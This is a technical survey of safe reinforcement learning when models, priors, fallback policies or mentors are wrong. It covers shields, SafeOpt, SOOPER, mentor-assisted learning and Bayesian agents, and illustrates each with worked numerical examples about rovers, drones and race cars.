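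They ran each version 100 times in each of five simulated environments. In one, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes without a shield and in none with the default shield. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the policy was again unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, because the danger builds up over a 100-step road. In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the default shield reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 99.2% to about 4%.

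In an aircraft collision task, however, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the shield's 5% threshold. The agent had found a mediocre route early on and gathered most of its data there. The intervals for that route were narrower, so it looked safer than less familiar alternatives, and the shield kept the agent on it. A pessimistic shield can therefore keep an agent away from safer options that it has little data on.

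| Shield | What the designer must know | What the method learns | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heck and colleagues | States, possible transitions and their exact probabilities | Which choices to allow | Overall risk stays within the limit |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Safety-relevant states, and either the possible transitions or their minimum probability | Probability intervals, from a simulator | The same, with the chosen confidence |
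| Brorholt and colleagues | States and possible transitions | Probability intervals, during training | None for training as a whole |

All three methods assume that probabilities stay the same over time, though Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' proof still holds if they change within the intervals. Collecting more data narrows the intervals, which leaves less room for change. For example, after 9 wheel slips in 9,000 trials, a 95% interval for the chance of slipping runs from about 0.05% to 0.2%. If a dust storm then raises the true chance to 2%, the interval is far too low. Adding 1,000 trials from the storm, with 20 slips, would raise the interval only to about 0.2% to 0.4%.

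### Constrained learning in the wrong environment

Constrained reinforcement learning usually limits a policy's average cost, such as its chance of an accident per episode. Designers often train the policy in a simulator and then use it in a real environment with somewhat different dynamics. If riskier behavior earns more reward, training tends to push the policy right up to the limit, leaving no margin for the difference in dynamics.

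Lobel and Parr's bound shows how much margin the designer might need. Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of an accident in 100 steps, and the simulator's error is at most 0.03% per step. The true risk can then exceed the simulated risk by at most 3 percentage points, so training to a limit of 2% is enough. With an error of 0.1% per step, the gap could reach 9.5 points, and even a policy that never had an accident in the simulator might break the limit.

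Another option is to require the policy to meet the constraint under every model in a set. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that recent work has extended penalty-based methods, such as the primal-dual method that Chen and colleagues tested, to sets of models. These methods often work well in practice but can't guarantee safety during training.

### Checking the model while acting

An agent can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and retreat when they disagree. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) built such a check for a small drone learning to fly up and down close to the ground.

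Their model combines known equations of motion with an unknown disturbance, such as wind, that depends on the drone's height and speed. A Gaussian process gives a range for the disturbance in each state. The method computes which states are safe if the disturbance always takes the worst value in its range. Inside this safe set the learning algorithm can take any action, and at the edge a safety controller takes over.

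Recomputing the safe set takes seconds or minutes, which is too slow for a drone in danger. In the meantime, the method uses each new measurement to update the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within its assumed range. This probability starts at 95%. It falls to about 83% if new measurements shift the estimated disturbance by one standard deviation, and to about 50% if they shift it to the edge of the range. Once the probability drops below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over, even if the drone is well inside its safe set.

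In one flight, the drone built a new model from only 10 seconds of data, and the resulting safe set was too large. The check detected that the measured disturbances repeatedly approached the edge of their range, and it kept the drone away from the ground until a model based on 20 seconds of data replaced the faulty one.

In another test, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. It stood on the floor and pointed slightly upward, so its effect grew as the drone descended. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it the drone detected the mismatch and stayed out of the affected area for the rest of the flight. Yang and colleagues name one successor, by Yu and colleagues, which uses an ensemble of models instead of the Gaussian process.

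### What a check can catch before harm occurs

The fan experiment is favourable to a runtime check, because the airflow was noticeable before the drone was low enough to crash. Fisac and colleagues' theory shows how much this matters. If the disturbance is currently within its range, the model remains valid for at least

margin / ((L_d + L_D) C) seconds.

Here the margin is the distance from the disturbance to the edge of its range, and C is the fastest rate at which the state can change. L_d and L_D are the Lipschitz constants of the disturbance and of the range. If the margin is 0.5, both Lipschitz constants are 1 and C is 2, the model is valid for at least 0.125 seconds. If the disturbance can change ten times as fast, this falls to about 0.023 seconds. The check therefore replaces a fixed bound on the disturbance with an assumption about how suddenly the disturbance can change. It would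 give no warning before the drone entered a sharp-edged column of air just above the floor.

After a warning, the agent also needs a safe response. Fisac and colleagues compute the safety controller's actions from the same model that the check has just cast doubt on. Their practical version guarantees only that, at the current state, these actions keep the drone at least as safe as before, with a probability no lower than the model's current reliability. A stronger version would check the model across a whole boundary around the danger, but available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time. In the fan test, climbing away from the floor was still the right response. If the model had been wrong about which way the motors pushed, the safety controller could have increased the danger.

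Rare accidents are even harder to anticipate. The earlier model puts the chance of an accident at 0.1% per step when it is really 0.3%. If accidents are the only evidence of this error, no check can detect it before the first accident. Near misses would help, but perhaps not enough. Suppose they are ten times as common as accidents, so the model predicts an average of 2 in 200 steps when the true average is 6. If the model were right, an alarm that goes off after 6 near misses would give a false warning within 200 steps less than 2% of the time. With the true probabilities, it would go off within 200 steps only about 55% of the time, and the chance of an accident in those steps would be 45%.

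## Safe starting points, fallback policies and mentors

A rover with an accurate map and an accurate model of its motors still needs a safe first move and often a safe way to retreat. A designer can provide these with a safe seed set, a fallback policy (a way of acting, possibly doing nothing, that is assumed to be safe whenever the agent invokes it), or a mentor.

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig explain that in robotics, safe starting points often come from a simulation or from engineers' knowledge. Either source can be wrong. A starting point can also be safe only under some conditions, because a robot's behaviour may depend on its battery level or the weather.

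### A seed that is unsafe

Suppose the designer of the worked example chooses x = 6 as the only seed. The function's value there is −1, below the threshold of 0. SafeOpt then does the following:

1. It gives the seed an interval from 0 upwards, because the designer has declared it safe.
2. The lower bound equals the threshold, so the seed certifies no other input. SafeOpt can try only the seed, and its first trial is unsafe.
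3. The reading is close to −1, and the Gaussian process gives an interval of, say, −1.25 to −0.75.
4. SafeOpt looks for the overlap between this interval and the one it assumed, and there is none.

The algorithm that Sui and colleagues published does not specify what to do with an empty interval. A programmer could treat it as an alarm and stop the run. If the program instead stores the two bounds separately, the seed keeps its lower bound of 0 and gets an upper bound of −0.75. The seed is then neither a potential maximizer nor a potential expander, so SafeOpt has no action left to try. In both cases, the error results in one unsafe action.

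A seed just below the threshold can do more damage. If its value were −0.1, the first interval would be about −0.35 to 0.15, which overlaps the assumed one. SafeOpt would keep trying the seed until the interval excluded 0. If the interval's half-width starts at 0.25 and shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of readings, this takes about seven unsafe trials.

However, the error does not spread to other inputs if the Gaussian process's intervals are valid, because an unsafe seed's lower bound then never rises above the threshold, so the seed never certifies a neighbour. Each additional seed still raises the chance that at least one is unsafe. In their text, Sui and colleagues ask for a seed set with at least one safe input, but their theorem requires every seed to be safe. With ten seeds, each independently 98% likely to be safe, the chance that at least one is unsafe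 is 18%.

### Harm that the readings do not show

SafeOpt can detect a bad seed because each trial immediately returns a reading of the quantity that defines safety. Suppose instead that a stimulation pattern produces a strong muscle response but slowly damages tissue, which the reading doesn't capture. The reading at the seed is 3, which agrees with the assumed interval. With L = 2, SafeOpt then certifies every pattern within 1.5 units of the seed, and many of those may cause the same damage. The error spreads in this way while the Gaussian process's uncertainty shrinks with every trial.

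If the damage appears after 30 trials, the agent may have used 30 harmful patterns by then, and it cannot tell from its data which ones caused the damage. The online conformal method has the same weakness, because it widens its intervals only after it learns that a trial was unsafe. The SafeOpt theorem is still correct, but it concerns the muscle response rather than the damage.

### Seeds cut off from other safe inputs

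A safe seed can be too close to the safety threshold for exploration to start. If inputs are 0.5 apart and L = 2, a seed whose value is 0.8 above the threshold certifies only the inputs within 0.4 units of it, which includes none of its neighbours. This is a particular problem in SafeOpt's original setting, where safety means good enough performance, so a poor seed is always close to the threshold.

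An unsafe stretch may also separate a safe seed from other safe points, as in the earlier case where the function turns upward at x = 6 and climbs steadily to 7 at x = 10. With a second seed at x = 10, a single reading of 7 certifies every point from there down to x = 6.5, which is where the far side becomes safe. But the designer has to know that x = 10 is safe without relying on data from the near side.

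The same thing happens when the agent chooses among whole policies. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the safe policies may form separate regions, and that safe updates can find only the region connected to the initial policies. Requiring a larger safety margin can split a connected region. For example, if inputs are safe wherever the safety function is at least zero, a dip to 0.3 between two high regions is still safe, but requiring a margin of 0.5 would separate the regions.

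*GoSafe* (2021) describes a way to get from one safe region of settings to another that is not connected to it. SafeOpt uses one setting for a whole experiment, although a robot could stop partway through. GoSafe learns a set of backup policies and the states from which to trigger them. It can then test a setting far from any certified one and switch to a backup policy if the robot is about to leave the states that the backups can handle. GoSafe therefore doesn't need a chain of safe settings between the two regions, but the robot must detect in time that it needs the backup, and the backup must work.

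### Exploring with a fallback policy

SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, centres on a cautious fallback policy called the prior policy. The designer supplies this policy, which can come from a simulator or recorded data. The agent explores with its own policy and switches to the prior policy when continuing might be unsafe.

Safety here means that the expected total cost of an episode stays within a budget d. Later costs count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. Before each action a in state s, the agent checks whether

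cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d,

where t is the number of steps taken and Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a and following the prior policy from then on. If the check fails, the agent switches to the prior policy for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 10 and discounting is negligible. If the agent has incurred a cost of 4 and Q is 5, the total is 9 and it may take the action. If it has incurred a cost of 6 and Q is still 5, the total is 11 and it must switch.

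The proof is again by induction. At the start, the agent either takes an action that passes the check or follows the prior policy, which is within budget by assumption. Whenever an action passes, the cost so far plus the worst-case cost of switching to the prior policy at the next step is below d in expectation, so the agent can always switch then and stay within budget in expectation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode.

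The Lipschitz constants, the RKHS bound and the well-calibrated model set make Q pessimistic enough. The worst model in the set is too hard to compute, so SOOPER predicts with its average model and adds a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty in the theorem can be very large. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 2, noise of 0.1, and a maximum of 1 for both the cost and the kernel, each unit of model uncertainty adds 5,940 to the estimated cost. With a budget of 10, the agent could then act on its own only if the total discounted uncertainty ahead were below about 0.0017.

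The agent improves its policy in a learned simulation, where an episode ends as soon as the check fails. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from that point, so it learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can safely earn more on its own. A bonus for visiting uncertain states makes it collect data that shrink the penalty. Wendl and colleagues prove that regret relative to the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, if the kernel's information gain grows slowly enough.

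SOOPER was the only method to stay within budget on all five simulated tasks, where the prior policies had been trained under dynamics that differed from the test environment's. On each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within budget. It also stayed within budget when it learned from camera images, and when its prior policy was trained on two million recorded transitions. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to steer around three tyres, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward without exceeding the budget in any of five repetitions.

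These are good results for a method that must work with an inaccurate simulator. But Wendl and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, so the theorem applies only if those estimates are well-calibrated. The budget limits only average cost, and they leave limits on the probability of entering particular states to future work. The prior policies were cautious by design, so the experiments did not test an unsafe one.

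### When the fallback policy is unsafe

If the prior policy is over budget from the start, the check offers no protection. Q may be above d for every action, and the rule then leaves the agent no option but to switch to the prior policy immediately, which breaks the constraint.

A prior policy that is unsafe only in some states need not cause an accident. If Q is accurate, it includes the high cost of relying on the prior policy in those states, so the check keeps the agent out of them unless that cost fits within the budget. An accident can happen when the model fails to predict that the prior policy is unsafe in a state. Suppose a race car's prior policy cannot steer on gravel, but the model treats gravel like tarmac. The agent has a budget of 10 and has incurred a cost of 2. It drives onto the gravel because it estimates that the prior policy would add only 5 from there. When the car begins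 to skid, the agent switches to the prior policy, which actually adds 30, bringing the total to 32.

A good safety record does not rule this out, because the prior policy may have been too cautious ever to drive on gravel. SOOPER is designed to visit states that the prior policy would avoid, and its exploration bonus favours unfamiliar ones. The designer therefore needs evidence of how the prior policy performs in the states where the agent will invoke it, which may be very different from the states it visits on its own.

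Other methods use a fallback policy's safety margin to allow some exploration. Liaw and Plaut describe a group of algorithms that assume the violation on any one step is bounded and a baseline policy meets the constraint by a known amount. If the limit on expected cost is 0.05, the baseline costs 0.02 and no action costs more than 1, the agent can try an unknown action 3% of the time and stay within the limit. If the baseline actually costs 0.04, the same exploration can bring the total to about 0.07, which exceeds the limit even though the baseline alone would meet it.

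### Doing nothing as the fallback

In Liaw and Plaut's setting, the agent can either commit to an existing policy or fall back on abstaining, which gives a reward of zero. As before, committing earns a positive reward at one familiar input, and the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

They first prove that an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Suppose the inputs are random, their average distance from the familiar input is infinite, and the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance. The agent then loses at least L × distance − 1 in the first round compared with abstaining, so its expected loss in that round is infinite.

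For example, let the distance exceed R with probability 1/R for every R above 1. Half of all inputs are then within 2 units, where committing loses little if L = 1. But inputs between 2 and 4 units away add about 0.69 to the average distance, those between 4 and 8 add the same amount, and so does each further doubling, so the average is infinite. Many bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once, and this theorem rules that out for such inputs. Waiting a fixed number of rounds first does not help, because the agent learns nothing about committing while it abstains. If the average distance is finite, the expected loss from one round is finite too, though it may still be unacceptable.

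Caution is also limited by the problem described earlier. If every input in a run of T rounds is at distance T, the expected loss can grow in proportion to T whether or not the agent ever commits. Committing with some probability does not help, because the expected loss is then a weighted average of those two losses. No algorithm can therefore guarantee sublinear regret, meaning average regret per round that shrinks to zero.

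Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut offer an algorithm for inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution. It abstains whenever the input is more than about ln T from the familiar one. It divides the region inside this radius into small cubes and commits in each cube until the data show that committing there is harmful. With n input dimensions, regret is at most of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (probability of an input beyond ln T),

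if L and the noise are held fixed. For any fixed distribution, this grows more slowly than T.

This algorithm is much less cautious than SafeOpt. It commits within the radius unless the evidence shows harm, whereas SafeOpt tries an input only if the evidence shows that it is safe. With L = 1 and a million rounds, a single commitment can bring a reward as low as about −14, when the best possible is 1. The bound is also slow to become useful. With one input dimension and constants ignored, its first term stays above T, the most an agent could lose by always abstaining, until about 25 million rounds.

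The algorithm must be given L and the noise level, and it assumes that abstaining is safe for every input. That assumption is reasonable for a program that declines to recommend a treatment, but false for a car that stops on a motorway or a surgical robot that freezes during an operation. If 1% of inputs lie beyond the radius and abstaining on each one reduces the reward by 50, the agent loses 500,000 in reward over a million rounds. It would never change its behaviour, because it does not estimate the reward for abstaining. Wendl and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier method by Wachi and colleagues, which relies on an emergency stop that can in effect freeze time in any state.

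### Asking a mentor

An agent with no safe policy of its own can ask for help from a mentor who has one. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that starts with no data about its environment, is never reset, and can ask a mentor what to do in the current state. It never observes rewards, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is how much less total reward it earns than the mentor would have earned from the same starting state.

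The local generalization condition limits the harm that reusing old answers can do. If the agent is in state s but takes the mentor's action for another state s′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most L × distance(s, s′) from what it would be with the mentor's action for s, where L is a constant. Plaut and colleagues give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which probably call for similar treatment. They also assume the same kind of condition for the probabilities of the next state.

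In each step, the agent does the following:

1. A default learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest state on record for which the mentor recommended that action.
3. If that state is more than ε away, the agent asks the mentor, takes the recommended action and adds the answer to its record.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks the mentor at random now and then, to correct the default algorithm. It doesn't need to know L, but it has to measure distances correctly.

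The random questions limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and each disagreement adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe. The following figures assume one state dimension, L = 1 and the simplest kind of mentor policy, and they leave out constants. In a run of a million steps, ε is 0.001 and the agent disagrees with the mentor at most about 330 times, which adds at most 0.33 to the total chance of catastrophe. In a run of 10¹² steps, ε is a millionth and the limit rises to about 21,000 disagreements, but these add at most about 0.02.

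A mistake can also leave the agent in worse states for the rest of the run. Plaut and colleagues therefore bound the lost reward by T + 1 times the total added risk. Up to logarithmic factors, both regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of state dimensions. Both are sublinear, so as T grows, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and the agent asks less often.

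The exponent is close to 1 unless n is small:

| State dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Steps needed before the agent asks 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 316,000 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

These figures leave out constants and a factor equal to the greatest distance between visited states, raised to the power n. If that distance is 2, the factor is 1,024 in ten dimensions. The number of questions depends on n because the agent needs an answer near every state it might visit, and the number of neighbourhoods grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded answers could considerably reduce the number of questions.

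The theorem also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show why by dividing the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections and choosing the right action in each at random, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds, 1,000 questions and L = 1. The agent asks no questions in at least 90% of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 0.000025, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all of them is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would have avoided it with certainty.

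### When the mentor or the similarity measure is wrong

The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so its value depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.9 and the agent's added risk is 0.02, the agent avoids it with probability at least 0.88. If the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, the guarantee provides almost no protection. Plaut, Zhu and Russell respond that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

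A doctor who always misjudges a certain kind of spot is still following a fixed policy, so the theorem holds and the agent inherits the error. But if a doctor who is normally right presses the wrong button for one 3 mm spot, the recorded answer may be disastrous for a 3.05 mm spot that the same doctor would treat correctly. The theorem then no longer applies, because local generalization fails. The agent will reuse the answer for similar spots without asking again, and since it never observes rewards, it cannot learn from the results that the advice was bad.

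Errors in the similarity measure are dangerous when they make different states look close together, because the agent then applies an old answer where it should have asked for help. Making similar states look far apart only causes the agent to ask too often. For example, a measure that records the size of a spot but not its location would treat two very different cases as identical. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

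In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) showed how such a detector can fail. They trained agents on the video game CoinRun, where an agent can learn a substitute goal that matches the real one only during training, and compared several rules for deciding when to ask for help. Asking for help improved performance consistently, but rules based on the agent's internal state triggered requests only after the agent had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, so a measure built on it could not detect that the coin had moved or that the situation was unfamiliar. The result comes from one game and one training method, but it shows that an agent's internal representation can lack a feature that matters for safety.

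### Reversibility and resets

Mentors are an alternative to assuming that the agent can recover from its errors. Plaut and colleagues compare their result with a 2012 paper by Ortner and Ryabko, who assumed recoverable errors and a similar kind of smoothness in infinite state spaces. The two regret bounds have the same exponent, (2n+1)/(2n+2). Judged by this exponent, replacing the recoverability assumption with a mentor does not slow learning, but someone has to answer the agent's questions.

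Also in 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety as the ability to recover. As Sui and colleagues describe it, the agent may use only policies that are ergodic with high probability, meaning that it can recover from any state it visits. SafeMDP's rule about return paths is a later version of this idea. Sui and colleagues note that the algorithms are far more complex than SafeOpt and have no guarantee of convergence, and that a policy that meets the requirement does not always exist. A rover on a slope too steep to climb, for example, has no reversible move. The requirement also doesn't rule out harm, since a rover could crush an instrument and still drive back to its base.

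Many experiments are reversible because people put the robot back at the start. SOOPER relies on these resets between episodes, and Wendl and colleagues point out that Berkenkamp and colleagues' method for finding a region of attraction needs a manual reset at every time step. They name learning from a single run without resets as an open problem for their own approach.

A reset may restore the robot's position without undoing other changes. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig note that each experiment causes wear. Suppose wear lowers the safety value of every setting by 0.001 per run. After 1,000 runs, a setting that started at 0.5 has a value of −0.5. SafeOpt would still certify that setting as safe, because the algorithm's lower bounds never fall.

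Agents can also try to learn which actions are reversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues that uses the order of events. If one state always comes before another in the data, the change from the first to the second is probably irreversible. The method has a theoretical basis but no formal regret guarantee, and it depends on how people collected the data. If the data include a rover at the bottom of a ledge and later at the top because an engineer carried it back up, the method may classify the drop as reversible.

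## Bayesian reinforcement learning with a wrong prior

A designer who does not know how often a wheel slips, or whether a drop is reversible, can give the agent a probability for each possibility instead of a fixed assumption. These probabilities form a prior over MDPs. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the agent updates this prior with every observation and acts on the resulting belief. Safety then depends on the prior, which a designer can get wrong as easily as a Lipschitz constant.

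### Acting on a belief

A Bayes-adaptive agent treats its belief as part of its state. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) calls the combination of physical state and belief a hyper-state. Each action can change both, because it moves the agent and produces an observation. A Bayes-optimal policy earns the highest expected reward under the prior, taking both effects into account. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a race car on an unfamiliar track. The Bayes-optimal driver brakes a few times early on to learn how slippery the track is, even though braking loses time.

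Suppose a rover comes to a slope that is firm with probability 90% and loose with probability 10%. Crossing earns a reward of 10 if the slope is firm, but a loose slope destroys the rover, for a reward of -200. Going round always earns 4. The rover can also test the soil first, which reduces its reward by 1 and reveals whether the slope is firm.

Exact planning is easy here but rarely possible in larger problems. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that adding the belief to the state makes the state space continuous, so the standard methods apply only in principle. *EUBRL* (2025) describes a common shortcut, which is to plan in the average of the possible models as if the belief would never change. Another shortcut is Thompson sampling, where the agent draws one model at random from its belief and takes the action that would be best if that model were true.

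| Method | What the rover does | Average reward | Chance of losing the rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal planning | Tests the soil | 8.4 | 0 |
| Average model | Goes round | 4 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | Crosses with probability 90% | −9.5 | 9% |

Planning with the average model and Thompson sampling are both shortcuts that miss the value of testing. Planning with the average model assumes that a test can't change the agent's belief, while an agent using Thompson sampling acts as if it already knew which model is true.

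All three agents in the table have the correct prior. If the designer had given loose soil a probability of zero, all three would cross immediately. Even the Bayes-optimal agent skips the test if that probability is below about 0.5%, because testing then lowers its expected return. The prior therefore determines whether the agent collects the evidence that could correct a wrong prior.

### A hazard with zero prior probability

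The agent updates its belief by multiplying each model's probability by the probability that the model gave to the latest observation, then rescaling the results to add up to one. A model with a prior probability of zero therefore stays at zero, whatever the agent observes.

Ruling out models also makes Bayesian agents efficient. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) considers a branching tree with a reward at one unknown endpoint. An agent that rules out each endpoint it finds empty is certain to get the reward eventually. With 10 levels of branching, the best policy without memory has an expected reward of 1/1,024. But ruling out a model is permanent, so it is harmful if the designer has wrongly ruled one out before the agent starts.

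Suppose the rover's prior assigns 90% probability to a healthy wheel, which slips on 1% of steps, and 10% to a worn wheel, which slips on 10%. It assigns zero probability to loose ground, which would also cause frequent slipping. After 6 slips in 50 steps, the probability of a worn wheel rises to 99.9%. If the ground is loose, further slips will strengthen the wrong explanation, and the rover's model will provide no reason to turn back before the slope gives way.

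An observation with zero probability under every model in the prior would be a clearer sign that the prior is wrong, but Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) lets the agent adopt any belief in that case, such as its original prior. This keeps the update defined, but the agent still does not learn what its prior left out.

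### When no model in the class is true

A prior can also fail realizability without leaving out a hazard entirely, if every model in it is somewhat wrong. To see where the belief then settles, take two models, A and B. Each observation x multiplies the odds of A against B by the ratio of the probabilities that they give to x. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes by

ln P_A(x) − ln P_B(x).

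Over many independent observations from the true distribution P, the average change per observation in the log odds of A against B approaches its expected value, D(P, B) − D(P, A). Here D(P, M) is the relative entropy, the average of ln P(x) − ln P_M(x) when x comes from P. If A has the smaller relative entropy, its log odds grow in proportion to the number of observations. In a finite class, the belief therefore settles on the model or models closest to P in relative entropy, provided they started with positive probability.

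Relative entropy is an average over all outcomes, so a rare outcome has little influence on it. Suppose a rover's action has three possible results:

| | Moves 1 square | Moves 2 squares | Falls | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Model A | 60% | 39.99% | 0.01% | 0.0014 |
| Model B | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.0202 |

Model B has the correct chance of a fall, and model A underestimates it by a factor of ten. But model A is more accurate about ordinary moves, which make up nearly all of the data. If the rover starts with even odds between the two models, the odds after 500 steps are typically about 12,000 to 1 in favour of A. A fall would shift the odds towards B by only a factor of ten, and falls happen once in 1,000 steps on average. Under model A, the chance of a fall within 1,000 steps is 9.5%, while the true chance is 63%.

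This calculation assumes that the agent keeps taking the same action. If the agent uses its belief to choose actions, the belief also affects which data it collects, and the closest model can differ between actions. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the behaviour of Thompson sampling in this situation as poorly understood, and begins its analysis with the two-action case.

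### The cost of a slightly wrong prior

A milder error is to include the true environment but give the possible environments the wrong probabilities. Simchowitz and colleagues measure this error by the total variation distance ε between the correct prior and the agent's. If ε = 0.01, the two priors never differ by more than one percentage point about any set of environments. They prove that, over a horizon of H steps, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most

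2H²εB

less on average than with the correct prior, where B is the largest possible gap in average reward between two actions. The argument has four steps:

1. Averaged over possible histories, the agent's belief at each step is within 2ε of the belief it would have had with the correct prior.
2. Thompson sampling draws its action from the belief, so the error changes the action at any given step with probability at most 2ε.
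3. Over the whole run, the probability that it changes any action is at most 2Hε.
4. A run that has changed can lose at most HB.

Suppose H = 100, ε = 0.01 and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The bound on the loss is then 200, but the total reward is at most 100, so the bound rules nothing out. Removing the factor of 2 would only lower it to 100, which is still too weak to be useful. To guarantee a loss of at most 5, ε would have to be at most 0.00025.

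A better analysis could not remove the dependence on H². Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss is close to H²ε/2 when there are many more actions than steps and ε is much smaller than 1/H.

Exact Bayes-optimal planning is less sensitive to a wrong prior than Thompson sampling. A prior error of ε changes the expected total reward of any fixed policy by at most HBε, so the loss is at most 2HBε, as with planning in a wrong model. With the numbers above, that is at most 2 out of 100. The bound for Thompson sampling has an extra factor of H because it draws a new model at every step, and the wrong prior can change the action at each draw.

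Designers can reduce ε by learning the prior from earlier tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues give methods for doing this with two standard families of priors. The number of earlier tasks needed grows as 1/ε², so reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.00025 would take 1,600 times as many. In a simulated problem with six actions and ten steps per task, their method performed nearly as well as the correct prior after exploring in 5,000 tasks.

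### Why the bound says little about rare disasters

Simchowitz and colleagues conclude that performance "degrades gracefully" as the prior gets worse. This is a fair description of one of their examples, a news website choosing articles, because a poor recommendation does little harm. The bound is proportional to B, so it is much weaker when losses can be large.

In the slope example, suppose the true probability of loose soil is 1% and the agent's prior gives it zero. The distance between the two priors is only 0.01. The agent crosses without testing, and its expected reward is about 1 lower than the best policy's. If the penalty for losing the rover were a million instead of 200, the same error would produce a shortfall of about 10,000.

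The proof also bounds the change in the probability of any event, including a disaster, by 2Hε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.0001, this is 2 percentage points, so a disaster that has a 0.1% chance under the correct prior could have a 2.1% chance under the wrong one. Guaranteeing an increase of at most 0.1 points would require an ε of at most 0.000005, and a designer has little hope of verifying a prior to that accuracy.

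Both bounds compare the agent with Thompson sampling under the correct prior. Thompson sampling can itself be dangerous, and in the table above it lost the rover 9% of the time. The bounds also average over environments drawn from the correct prior, so an agent that ignores a hazard present in 1% of environments does well on average even though it fails whenever the hazard is present.

### Evidence that the prior matters less with more data

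Some results suggest that the choice of prior hardly matters in the long run. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) varied the mean and spread of a Gaussian prior and found almost the same regret each time. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) proves that a very spread-out prior adds regret only during an initial period of learning. The bound on this added regret grows in proportion to the prior's standard deviation, but later regret does not depend on the prior's spread.

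Gaussian priors give some probability to every range of values, so data can eventually correct them. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that Thompson sampling can be highly sensitive to a prior that puts too little probability on the best action being best. The agent may then try that action so rarely that its regret per step never goes to zero.

The one-off loss matters most for safety because it comes from the agent trying very poor actions at the start, before it has learned to avoid them.

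Another approach lets the agent choose among several priors as it learns. *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling* (2025) analyses such a method and assumes the true prior is one of the candidates, so the realizability assumption now applies to the list of priors.

### A more accurate prior that was less safe

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) reports a case where a better prior made a simulated agent less safe during training. The agent had to cross a narrow, slippery bridge on a 20-by-20 grid. Each move had a 96% chance of going in the intended direction and a 1% chance of each of four other results.

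The agent could see which squares within two steps were unsafe. Before acting, it estimated the chance that each action would lead to an unsafe square within two steps, assuming it chose the safest action afterwards. It added an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate, which shrank as it revisited a state, and ruled out actions for which the sum exceeded a risk limit. If it ruled out every action, it took the one with the lowest estimated risk.

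The prior was a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a record of imaginary past moves. Each real move adds one to the count for its outcome. The accurate prior started with 96 imaginary moves in the intended direction and 1 for each other outcome. The vaguer prior started with 12 in the intended direction and 1 for each other outcome, and the uninformative prior started with 1 for every outcome. The results below are averages over ten agents.

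| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Entries into unsafe squares | Successful crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 417.9 | 506.0 |
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 54.2 | 404.3 |
| Vaguer | 1% | 500 | 0.5 | 384.6 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 14.4 | 407.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 1.1 | 421.3 |

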